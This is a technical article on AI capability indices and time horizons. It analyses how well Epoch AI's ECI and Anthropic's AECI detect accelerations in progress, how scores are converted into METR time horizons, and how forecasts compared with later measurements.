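Ho and colleagues call the small effect of the last change surprising and do not explain it. In ordinary regression, if models come out at a steady rate, the error in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period to the power of 1.5. The time needed to detect a change in slope is then proportional to (noise / change in slope)^(2/3). Raising the noise eightfold should make detection take 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long, which matches the simulations almost exactly. But by the same rule, an eightfold speed-up, which changes the slope seven times as much as a doubling does, should take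 about a quarter as long to detect.

The most likely explanation is that detection takes a minimum amount of time. At 60 models a year, only 10 to 15 new models appear in two to three months, and only some of them set a record. No method can estimate a new slope, however steep, until several record-setting models exist. Since the method already detects a doubling of the pace after two or three months, it can't detect a larger speed-up much sooner. Very fast progress may also make the scores less informative. At eight times the ordinary pace, models gain 1.1 units in three months while new benchmarks become only 0.14 units harder, so more scores pass 95% and drop out.

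### False alarms

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on artificial data with no speed-up. It falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of runs on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

The rate is high partly because the fit can place the bend near the end of the data, where a few models determine the new slope. Ordinary progress adds 0.09 units in two months, so an extra 0.09 units doubles the apparent pace over that period. In the example settings, that is less than two standard deviations of the noise, and one model with a lucky score can add that much. Record-setting models are also more likely than others to have lucky scores, because luck helps a model set a record.

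A detection should therefore change a reader's mind only moderately. The table shows the chance that a reported doubling is real, assuming the method never misses a real one, for a reader who had put the chance of a real doubling at 10% or 50%.

| False-alarm rate | Chance beforehand 10% | Chance beforehand 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 44% | 88% |
| 38% | 23% | 72% |
| 54% | 17% | 65% |

Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

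The noise in real data may also differ from the simulated noise, which follows a normal distribution. One statistical test of the real residuals found no departure from that distribution, but several others found one.

The 2024 acceleration narrowly fails the paper's test. On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, against a threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The case for a change of pace in 2024 therefore also depends on other evidence, particularly the similar change in METR's time horizons, which come from different tests.

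### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used Epoch AI's code and combined its own test results with Epoch AI's public scores, which include those of other developers' models. It fitted all the scores together so that the benchmarks share one difficulty scale. Most of the roughly 300 models come from Epoch AI's public dataset, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. If Anthropic tested a model in several configurations, such as with and without written-out reasoning, each configuration counts as a separate model.

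The two sources are weakly linked because Anthropic has only a few overlapping models and evaluations. If those results give a wrong estimate of how hard the private tests are compared with the public ones, every Claude model scored mainly on private tests will be rated too high or too low relative to its rivals.

A thin link distorts comparisons between Claude models less, because an error that shifts all their scores by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. An error that multiplies all the gaps by the same factor cancels out when one slope is divided by another.

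The index also has too few hard benchmarks. Most were easier than Mythos Preview's level, so its score was less certain than those of earlier models. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

### The slope ratio

To look for a speed-up, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each Claude model, keeps only the models that advanced the company's own frontier, and fits a two-piece line. Ho and colleagues let the fit choose the date of the bend, but Anthropic places it at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later slope is between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model marks the bend.

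Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is the right check against false alarms, but the card includes no figures from it. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable in other checks, which removed groups of benchmarks or models, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" across the changes it tried. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

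The cards for later models mostly compare each new model with the old trend.

| Model | Card | AECI when published (95% interval) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.9 (156.2–162.8), published in June | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | – | 1 point above the old trend, ratio unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | – | Not a new frontier model, ratio unchanged |
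| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | As far above the old trend as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | First Opus model on the higher trend |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | No further change of slope |

The figures for Opus 4.7 come from its system card, as quoted by a commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview. The old trend rises 13.6 points a year and is based on eight models. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. The figures for Opus 5 come from thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

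These scores come from successive fits, so they are not strictly comparable. By September, a new fit had lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5 and Opus 5's from 162.1 to 160.7. Mythos 5.1 led Mythos 5 by 2.5 points in that fit, but by only 0.7 points when compared with Mythos 5's June score.

### A jump or a faster pace

A single jump can produce ratios like these without any lasting change of pace. Suppose that Claude models always gain *g* points a year, apart from one jump of *J* points. If the later line starts *T* years before the model that jumped and ends at that model, then:

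slope ratio = 1 + *J*/(*gT*)

For Mythos Preview, *J*/*g* is 5.8/13.6, or 0.43 years. The ratio is 3.6 if the bend is placed two months before the model and 1.9 if it is placed six months before. These values are close to the range in the April card, which suggests that most of the spread comes from how recent the chosen bend was.

The formula also implies that the ratio falls over time if the jump does not repeat. Anthropic interprets the later models this way. In its September card, it describes Mythos Preview as a probable "one-time event" that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

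The later ratios of 1.7, from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card, and 1.9, from METR's October assessment, may not contradict this. If releases were evenly spaced over a year and the same jump came in the middle, as Mythos Preview did between October 2025 and October 2026, a straight line fitted to that year would be about 1.6 times as steep as the old trend. METR's 95% interval includes this value. A faster pace in the months after the jump would be better evidence of a speed-up than the ratio for the whole year.

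The June card relies on such evidence but has little of it. Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview had started a run of compounding gains, Mythos 5 would have departed further from the old trend. But the models were only two months apart, and a doubled pace would have added about 2.3 extra points in that time, while the interval for Mythos 5 is 8 points wide. Some of the error is probably common to both models and cancels out, but the result fits a doubled pace almost as well as an unchanged one.

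The bend may also depend on Anthropic's private tests. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI. The private tests may cover work at which Anthropic's models have improved unusually fast, or they may separate strong models better than public tests do.

### How the index counts in Anthropic's judgement

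Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. One of the policy's thresholds is met if AI could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. In its system cards, the company tests the second condition by checking for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

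The April ratios were close to or above 2, so the judgement depended on what had caused the bend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. It calls this its most direct evidence, but the hardest to support in public because the research is sensitive. It also says that when staff followed up several early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported.

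Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic calculates that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because testing promising ideas still takes computing power. By its estimate, a twofold speed-up would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. METR, in comments included in the September card, said it suspects that the staff's estimates were too high, which would strengthen the argument that progress has sped up less than twofold.

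The company argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have helped build itself. The index therefore cannot show a model's effect on research until its successors exist.

The AECI still matters as evidence of the pace of progress, and there is now less other evidence. In June, Anthropic assessed the pace using the AECI, unpublished internal measures, and a set of automated research tasks. By then, models had passed the highest human benchmarks on nearly all of those tasks, and by September the company had stopped running them, leaving the AECI and the internal measures. Outsiders cannot check the internal measures, since Anthropic removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report. Anthropic's most important evidence on whether AI could replace its researchers is its own daily use of the models.

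Anthropic says it is less confident than it was because the tasks are saturated and there are early signs of a possible acceleration. It also acknowledges that its indicators lag, so a very recent acceleration would be hard for it to measure.

### Whether a time horizon could show a speed-up as soon

The simulated detection time of two to three months assumes dozens of models a year, each tested on several benchmarks. METR measures far fewer models. From June 2024 to November 2025, when both datasets are fairly complete, a new model set a record on METR's scale about every six weeks. Three months of faster progress would therefore show up in about two record-setting models.

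The width of the intervals matters more. If the pace doubles, the frontier gains an extra year's worth of ordinary progress over the old trend every year. The speed-up becomes detectable roughly when this lead exceeds the distance from a model's estimate to the top of its interval.

| Measure and model | Estimate to top of interval | Lead gained per year if the pace doubles | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
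| 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 doublings | 4.1 doublings | 7 months |
| AECI, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 7.0 points | 13.6 points | 6 months |
| Public ECI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 points | 14 points | 6 weeks |

The times are only approximate, partly because the publishers calculate their intervals differently. The public ECI has 90% intervals that leave out uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, so six weeks is too optimistic. Models tested on the same tasks also share some of their errors, so the difference between two models is more certain than their intervals suggest. The time horizon would still probably need several months longer than the public index.

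A faster pace would also take models past the hardest tasks in METR's suite sooner. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that very few tasks in TH1.1 take a person more than 16 hours. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but without an upper limit, the test could have missed a larger advance.

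An index has the same shortage if its benchmarks are too easy. Epoch AI tested four measures for a speed-up and found that the main constraint was how few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of model releases. It also cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates when the trend changed on each scale. Because these estimates use data that came later, they do not show how soon an observer in 2024 could have noticed the change. The 2024 acceleration therefore does not settle which measure would give the earlier warning.

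## Formulas that convert an index score into a time horizon

An ECI score has no unit, so some researchers convert it into a time horizon, which is easier to understand. In the usual formula, the logarithm of the horizon is a linear function of the ECI score. This linear relationship follows from the formulas of the two scales if one assumption holds.

### Why the line should be straight

A model succeeds half the time when its capability *C* equals the difficulty *D* in the ECI's formula, and when its horizon *h* equals the human time *t* in METR's. Suppose that every task also has a difficulty on the index's scale, and that this difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Then, for some constants *u* and *v*:

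*D*(*t*) = *u* + *v* ln *t*

A model with capability *C* succeeds half the time on the task whose difficulty is *C*. The length of that task is the model's horizon, so *C* = *u* + *v* ln *h*, which rearranges to:

ln *h* = (*C* − *u*)/*v*

Suppose a one-hour task has a difficulty of 140 ECI points and each doubling in length adds 5 points. A two-hour task then has a difficulty of 145, and a four-hour task has a difficulty of 150. A model with an ECI of 150 has a horizon of four hours, and a model with an ECI of 155 has a horizon of eight.

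Substituting *D*(*t*) into the ECI's score formula also gives METR's success curve, with *β* = *αv*. If all tasks have the same slope *α*, then *β* is the same for all models, and the 80% horizon follows a second line parallel to the first.

Liu and colleagues inferred task difficulties from models' results, and those difficulties support the assumption for METR's own tasks. But the ECI uses different benchmarks, and nobody has timed people on most of them.

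### What would bend it

The line would curve upwards if long tasks were less difficult than their length suggests. Suppose each doubling adds 5 points of difficulty up to eight hours and only 2.5 points after that. A gain of 5 points on the index would take a model from four hours to eight, and the next 5 would take it to 32.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate programming and research, reports strong disagreement among forecasters about the extent to which horizons grow faster than exponentially as developers add "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods). In the group's own forecasting model, the ECI is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so any such extra growth would appear as an upward curve in a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the ECI.

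Errors in the ratings of long tasks can produce the same curve without any change in the models. METR estimated that such errors had inflated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly half while barely affecting older models, which would bend the curve in this way.

The relationship can also stop being linear if developers improve some skills faster than others. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the ECI includes maths, science and images. If progress in software alone sped up, the horizon would rise faster than the index. Epoch AI cautions that even though the index is linear, other measures do not necessarily change linearly with it.

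### The published formula

Ho and colleagues estimated the line from models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon. They chose about 60% of these models at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% to check it. The result is:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The R² for predicting time horizons from the index is 0.85. Repeating the exercise with the logit of each benchmark's scores in place of the capability tests whether the index adds anything to a single benchmark. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, meaning their predictions were worse than using the average horizon of all models. The result for SWE-bench Verified is surprising, because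 repairing real software is closer to METR's tasks than most of what the index covers.

Six benchmarks beat the index, including FrontierMath with 0.97 on only about ten models. None of the six had more than 13 models, about half as many as the index, so the index had about 26 and the 40% kept for checking would have been about ten. If FrontierMath's models were split the same way, its 0.97 comes from about four. The index's 0.85 is more trustworthy, but it also comes from a small sample.

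The next table applies the formula to nine models, using the capabilities that Ho and colleagues list. The measured horizons come from TH1.0, METR's only suite at the time.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon, TH1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
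| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 41 minutes |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 93 minutes | 79 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The paper's text doesn't give a unit next to the equation, but only minutes makes sense. If the result were in seconds, GPT-5's horizon would be three minutes, and if it were in hours, it would be more than a week.

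The formula's typical error on these models is a factor of about 1.5, and its direction depends on the developer. All three Claude models have longer horizons than the formula predicts, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3. OpenAI's four reasoning models have horizons 11% to 24% shorter than predicted. METR used a lower reasoning setting for o1, o3 and GPT-5, which explains part of OpenAI's shortfall but not the Claude models' longer horizons. Using one line for every developer can therefore underestimate a Claude model's horizon by about a factor of two, equivalent to several months of progress.

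METR's move to the TH1.1 task suite changed the measured time horizons that the formula is meant to estimate. For GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, the formula's values lie between the measurements on the old suite and those on TH1.1. For example, GPT-5's time horizon is 137 minutes on the old suite and 214 on TH1.1, while the formula gives 181.

### How many ECI points make a doubling

On the paper's scale, the horizon doubles when capability rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188 units. One unit is about 24 points on the public index, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. In ECI points, the formula becomes:

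horizon in minutes ≈ 8.2 × 2^((ECI − 130)/4.5)

This is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gives for the time of the index's launch. The difference is small over one or two doublings but compounds. Over the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the horizon grows 22-fold at 4.5 points per doubling and 16-fold at 5.

The direction of the regression makes about as much difference. Ho and colleagues fitted the line that best predicts horizons from capabilities, which gives 4.5 points per doubling. The line that best predicts capabilities from horizons would have a different slope, because noise flattens each line towards the average of the variable it predicts. With an R² of 0.85, that line gives 0.85 × 4.5 = 3.8 points per doubling, though this is exact only if the R² was calculated on the models used in the fit. Both variables contain errors, so the underlying rate probably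 lies between 3.8 and 4.5 points per doubling.

A different set of tasks can give a different rate. The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons for ten models on WeirdML, one of the ECI's benchmarks. The horizons range from 24 minutes for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every five months. A straight-line fit of these horizons against the same models' scores in Epoch AI's September table has an R² of 0.96 and gives a doubling of the horizon every 5.8 points.

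Despite the high R², the relationship between ECI and the WeirdML horizon has a bend. The horizon doubled every 3.6 ECI points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every 7.4 points from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6. This is probably because ECI began rising faster with reasoning models, while progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Epoch AI built a separate index from WeirdML results and found that a single straight line over time fitted it best. It suggests that WeirdML's rules, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, differ from the conditions for which developers have recently trained their models. It also warns that there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and the early horizons have wide intervals, so the size of the bend is uncertain.

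The level differs even more than the slope. GPT-5 has a horizon of 14.5 hours on WeirdML, four times METR's TH1.1 figure and six times its TH1.0 figure. An ECI of 150 therefore corresponds to a particular task length only for a given set of tasks and a given way of timing people on them.

| Basis of the estimate | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rule at the index's launch | 5 |
| Formula of Ho and colleagues | 4.5 |
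| The same data, with the regression reversed | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 on TH1.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 on TH1.1 | 4.0 |
| Growth rates of both scales since 2024 | 3.9 |
| WeirdML horizons, ten models | 5.8 |

All these figures also depend on the two models that fix the index's scale. Epoch AI says it may revisit those calibration points as it adds models and benchmarks. If it placed the same two models 10 points apart, every figure in the table would halve.

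### The doubling time and the forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues used their formula to convert the trend in capabilities into a trend in time horizons. They estimate that frontier models gain 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). In the main text, they equate this with a horizon doubling time of around five months, but in the footnote to the same sentence they calculate about four.

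The footnote is right. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. A doubling time of five months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, the slow end of the interval. The rule of 5 points per doubling would give 4.6 months, which is closer to five, since 0.55 units is about 13 points.

The paper also extends the trend by three years, to October 2028, and converts the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. It is inconsistent about the capability behind this forecast. The main text gives about 4.4 units and the appendix gives 4.5, but adding the stated rise of 1.65 to GPT-5's 2.65 gives 4.3.

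| Capability in October 2028 | Horizon in hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1,330 | 8 | 33 |
| 4.4 | 1,923 | 11 | 48 |
| 4.5 | 2,781 | 17 | 70 |

Only 4.5 gives 17 weeks, and only if a week has 168 hours, as if the person worked day and night. METR measures human time in hours of work, so its eight-hour tasks take a person a full working day. Seventeen 168-hour weeks are 2,856 hours, so the formula's forecast is a task that takes a person 71 weeks at 40 hours a week, with a confidence interval of 11 to 126 working weeks.

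Readers who take "17 weeks" to mean a four-month project will therefore underestimate the forecast by a factor of 4.2. At the paper's rate of growth, models would reach a horizon of 17 working weeks about eight and a half months before October 2028.

The interval also suggests that the central figure is too high. Its ends correspond to capabilities of 4.00 and 4.66, whose midpoint of 4.33 is close to the 4.3 that comes from adding the rise to GPT-5's score. A capability of 4.3 would give a forecast less than half as long.

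All of these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Measured horizons for the nine models in the earlier table run from 5 minutes to a little over two hours, a range of fewer than five doublings, and the forecast lies about ten doublings above the longest of them. Using 5 points per doubling instead of 4.5 would halve the forecast, and even a slight curve in the line could change it far more. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and note that slower growth in computing power, or AI's own contribution to research, could change the trend.

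### The error margin of a converted score

Converted scores can look more precise than METR's measurements. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 150.0, with a 90% interval from 148.0 to 152.7. The formula converts this to a horizon of 180 minutes, with an interval from 133 to 274 minutes, which is about one doubling.

METR's 95% interval for the same model on TH1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's original, wider interval on TH1.0, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or three and a half doublings. METR's intervals are wider than the converted score's partly because they cover 95% rather than 90%. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the converted score would be about a fifth wider, or 1.25 doublings.

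The larger reason is that the converted interval includes only the uncertainty in the ECI score, and leaves out the uncertainty in the line and the scatter of models around it. For example, GPT-5's ECI is 150 by definition and has no interval, so the same procedure would give it a horizon of exactly 181 minutes, although METR's two measurements are 137 and 214 minutes.

The errors on the nine models in the earlier table give a more realistic range. If the formula is typically off by a factor of 1.5, about 90% of models should fall within a factor of 2 of its prediction. For Claude Opus 4.5, that range is about 90 to 360 minutes, or two doublings. It still leaves out uncertainty about the slope, but it contains METR's estimates of 289 and 320 minutes, which both lie above the narrower interval. With the scatter around the line included, a converted score is no more precise than METR's measurement,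 but it is available for the many models METR has not tested.

### Converting the index into revenue

The AI Futures Project uses the ECI to estimate quantities other than time. It wants to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It first based this forecast on METR's horizons but came to see the method as weak, partly because nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It has since added two other methods, one of them based on the leading developer's revenue.

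The group finds that this revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. As with horizons, the logarithm of revenue rises linearly with the index. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so revenue has doubled every 4.5 points, as the horizon does in the formula of Ho and colleagues. The two formulas imply that the leading developer's revenue has been roughly proportional to the horizon of its models.

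The match may well be a coincidence. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its formula leaves these out. With the ECI rising 15 points a year, the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has for several years. But the group expects growth to slow soon and uses a rate of five to seven times a year.

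The other new method relies on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and uses the index to adjust the estimate of how fast uplift grows. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the index.

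Anthropic's own figures support a correction of this size. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend, so the seven months between surveys contained about twelve months of ordinary progress. The 3.6 doublings over those twelve months work out to one every 3.3 months. The correction does not account for errors in the surveys, which the group thinks probably overstate uplift. The group expects this to have little effect on the doubling time unless the overstatement has been growing.

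## Predicted time horizons compared with later measurements

Several people have used index scores to forecast a model's time horizon before METR published its measurement. Their errors are easiest to compare in doublings, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of METR's value to the forecast. An error of +1 means that METR's horizon was twice as long as the forecast, and −1 means half as long. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's horizons for 19 models, as corrected in March 2026. The comparisons below use those values, some of which are lower than METR's original figures.

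### Epoch AI's forecasts of December 2025

Mordi, writing for the news site AIgazine, reported that Epoch AI had used a fitted relation with an R² of 0.92 to convert the ECI scores of three new models into time horizons. Dan (2025), in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, repeated the figures as if they were measurements, five days before METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart. METR added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in early February.

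| Model | Forecast | METR's 50% horizon (95% interval) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours (2.3–6.5) | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours (3.2–14.4) | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.7) | +0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the longest forecast horizon and the shortest measured one. GPT-5.2 had a longer horizon than Opus 4.5 in both the forecasts and the measurements. The forecasts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lie inside METR's intervals, and the forecast for Opus 4.5 lies just below its interval.

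An R² of 0.92 is consistent with errors of roughly this size. The horizons of models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 span about 5.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 1.6 doublings, and the 8% of variance the line leaves unexplained would correspond to a typical error of about half a doubling. The three forecasts were only 0.9 doublings apart from first to last, so errors of half a doubling could easily change their order.

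Some of the error came from the index scores, which Epoch AI has since revised. An early Epoch AI table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 4.5 points per doubling, that interval is about one and a half doublings wide. Epoch AI's later page *GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5.2 at 155, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Opus 4.5 at 152. These scores correctly place GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro but still put Opus 4.5 last, although METR's horizon for it is 1.3 times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's.

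METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is also fairly uncertain. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. METR's curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it has to average over this reversal, and the point where it crosses 50% depends heavily on a few long tasks.

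### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. A forum user then tried to forecast both models' time horizons with an extended version of the ECI. The user added four benchmarks on which developers had reported scores for recent models: SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), GDPval-AA (office work) and ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles). The user refitted the item response model and used ten benchmarks that either were agentic, meaning the model works through a job in many steps, or required difficult reasoning.

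The next step was to regress the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the fitted capability, using eight models from 2025. The strongest model got twice the weight of the weakest, on the reasoning that new models resemble recent ones more than old ones. The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well.

The new models had few scores, four for Opus 4.6 and three for Codex. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The line put Codex's horizon close to 8.7 hours, the average guess in a poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers. It put Opus 4.6's horizon far above the followers' guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because of the model's high score on ARC-AGI-2.

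The forecaster distrusted that result because developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good. Claude models had also fallen slightly below the line in the past, while several OpenAI models had landed above it. The forecaster therefore estimated 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

On 20 February the forecaster added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scores on many of the benchmarks, and refitted everything. The new scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had new results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest predicted time horizon, at 11 hours. A single new model can reorder the others when so few scores link the benchmarks.

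METR published its measurements the same day. According to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, the first values were 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 for Codex. A correction two weeks later lowered them to 12.0 and 5.8 hours.

| Model | Followers' guess | Forecaster's estimate | METR, corrected | Errors in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours | +0.6 and +0.5 |
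| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours | −0.6 and −0.5 |

The guesses were right about the general level of the two models' horizons but wrong about the gap between them. The geometric mean is 8.3 hours for the followers' two guesses and 8.4 hours for METR's two values. But METR's horizon for Opus is twice its horizon for Codex, while the followers expected Codex to be ahead and the forecaster expected almost no difference.

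The forecaster's first fit ranked the models in the right order, and both the adjustment by judgement and the refit with more data made the ranking worse. But the first fit wasn't necessarily sound. Its ranking of Opus in the lead depended on visual puzzles, which have little in common with METR's tasks, and most of that lead disappeared once Gemini 3.1 Pro's results gave a better estimate of how hard the puzzles were.

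### Two forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Two forecasters estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview before METR published a result, and their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5.

Donahue built an index from the scores that developers report for their own models, because those were the only scores available for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. A straight line fitted to 14 models from the reasoning-model era (R² = 0.977) predicted a 50% horizon of 16.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours for Mythos Preview.

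In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the statistician Alex Barry used the AECI instead. Anthropic had published it only as a chart, so he read the values off the chart and fitted a line to METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. He forecast horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80% for Mythos Preview, and 18.8 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. Barry has consulted for both METR and Epoch AI, but says the forecasts use only public information.

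He also found an error in Anthropic's first chart, which set the scale's 130-point mark using the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June release. This should not affect his method, because the fitted line adjusts to any change of scale.

The choice of index probably explains most of the difference between Barry's and Donahue's results, since both used METR's published horizons to convert scores. Donahue's score for Mythos Preview came from ten benchmarks, several of them close to saturation. The model scored 94.5% on GPQA and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which left little room to measure its lead over earlier models. The AECI's private benchmarks may measure this lead better, although most of them were also too easy.

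METR published its result on 8 May, for an early version of the model.

| Source | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Error at 80%, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue, 7 April | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours | +0.2 |
| Barry, first forecast | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours | −0.8 |
| Barry, after the Opus 4.8 card | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours | −0.6 |
| METR, early version | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours | |

The 50% result can't show which forecast was more accurate, because both are above the 16-hour limit of METR's suite. Barry had anticipated this, saying that only his 80% forecasts could be checked. His fit for the 80% horizon was looser than his other fit, which had an R² above 0.99, so METR tested the weaker of his two relations.

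His 50% forecasts are all about seven times as long as his 80% forecasts. If that ratio also held for the version METR tested, its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. That would be consistent with METR's lower bound, much shorter than Barry's forecast, and longer than Donahue's.

### From 25 evaluations to 11

Barry's lower figures come from *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, which he wrote when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May. According to the system card for Opus 4.8, the model's AECI estimate uses 11 evaluations, while estimates for earlier launches used 25. Every score on Anthropic's new chart had changed slightly, so Barry inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them all from the smaller set.

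That reading is plausible, but the card's sentence mentions only Opus 4.8, and older scores can also shift when Anthropic adds a new model to the fit.

Barry extracted the new values and refitted his line.

| Model | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 hours | – | 2.8 hours |
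| Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours |

All the forecasts for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fell by about a quarter of a doubling. The ratio between the two models hardly changed, with Mythos Preview's horizon 2.1 times that of Opus 4.7 before the new edition and 2.2 times after. The AECI comparison between the two Claude models therefore changed less with the new edition than the conversion into hours did.

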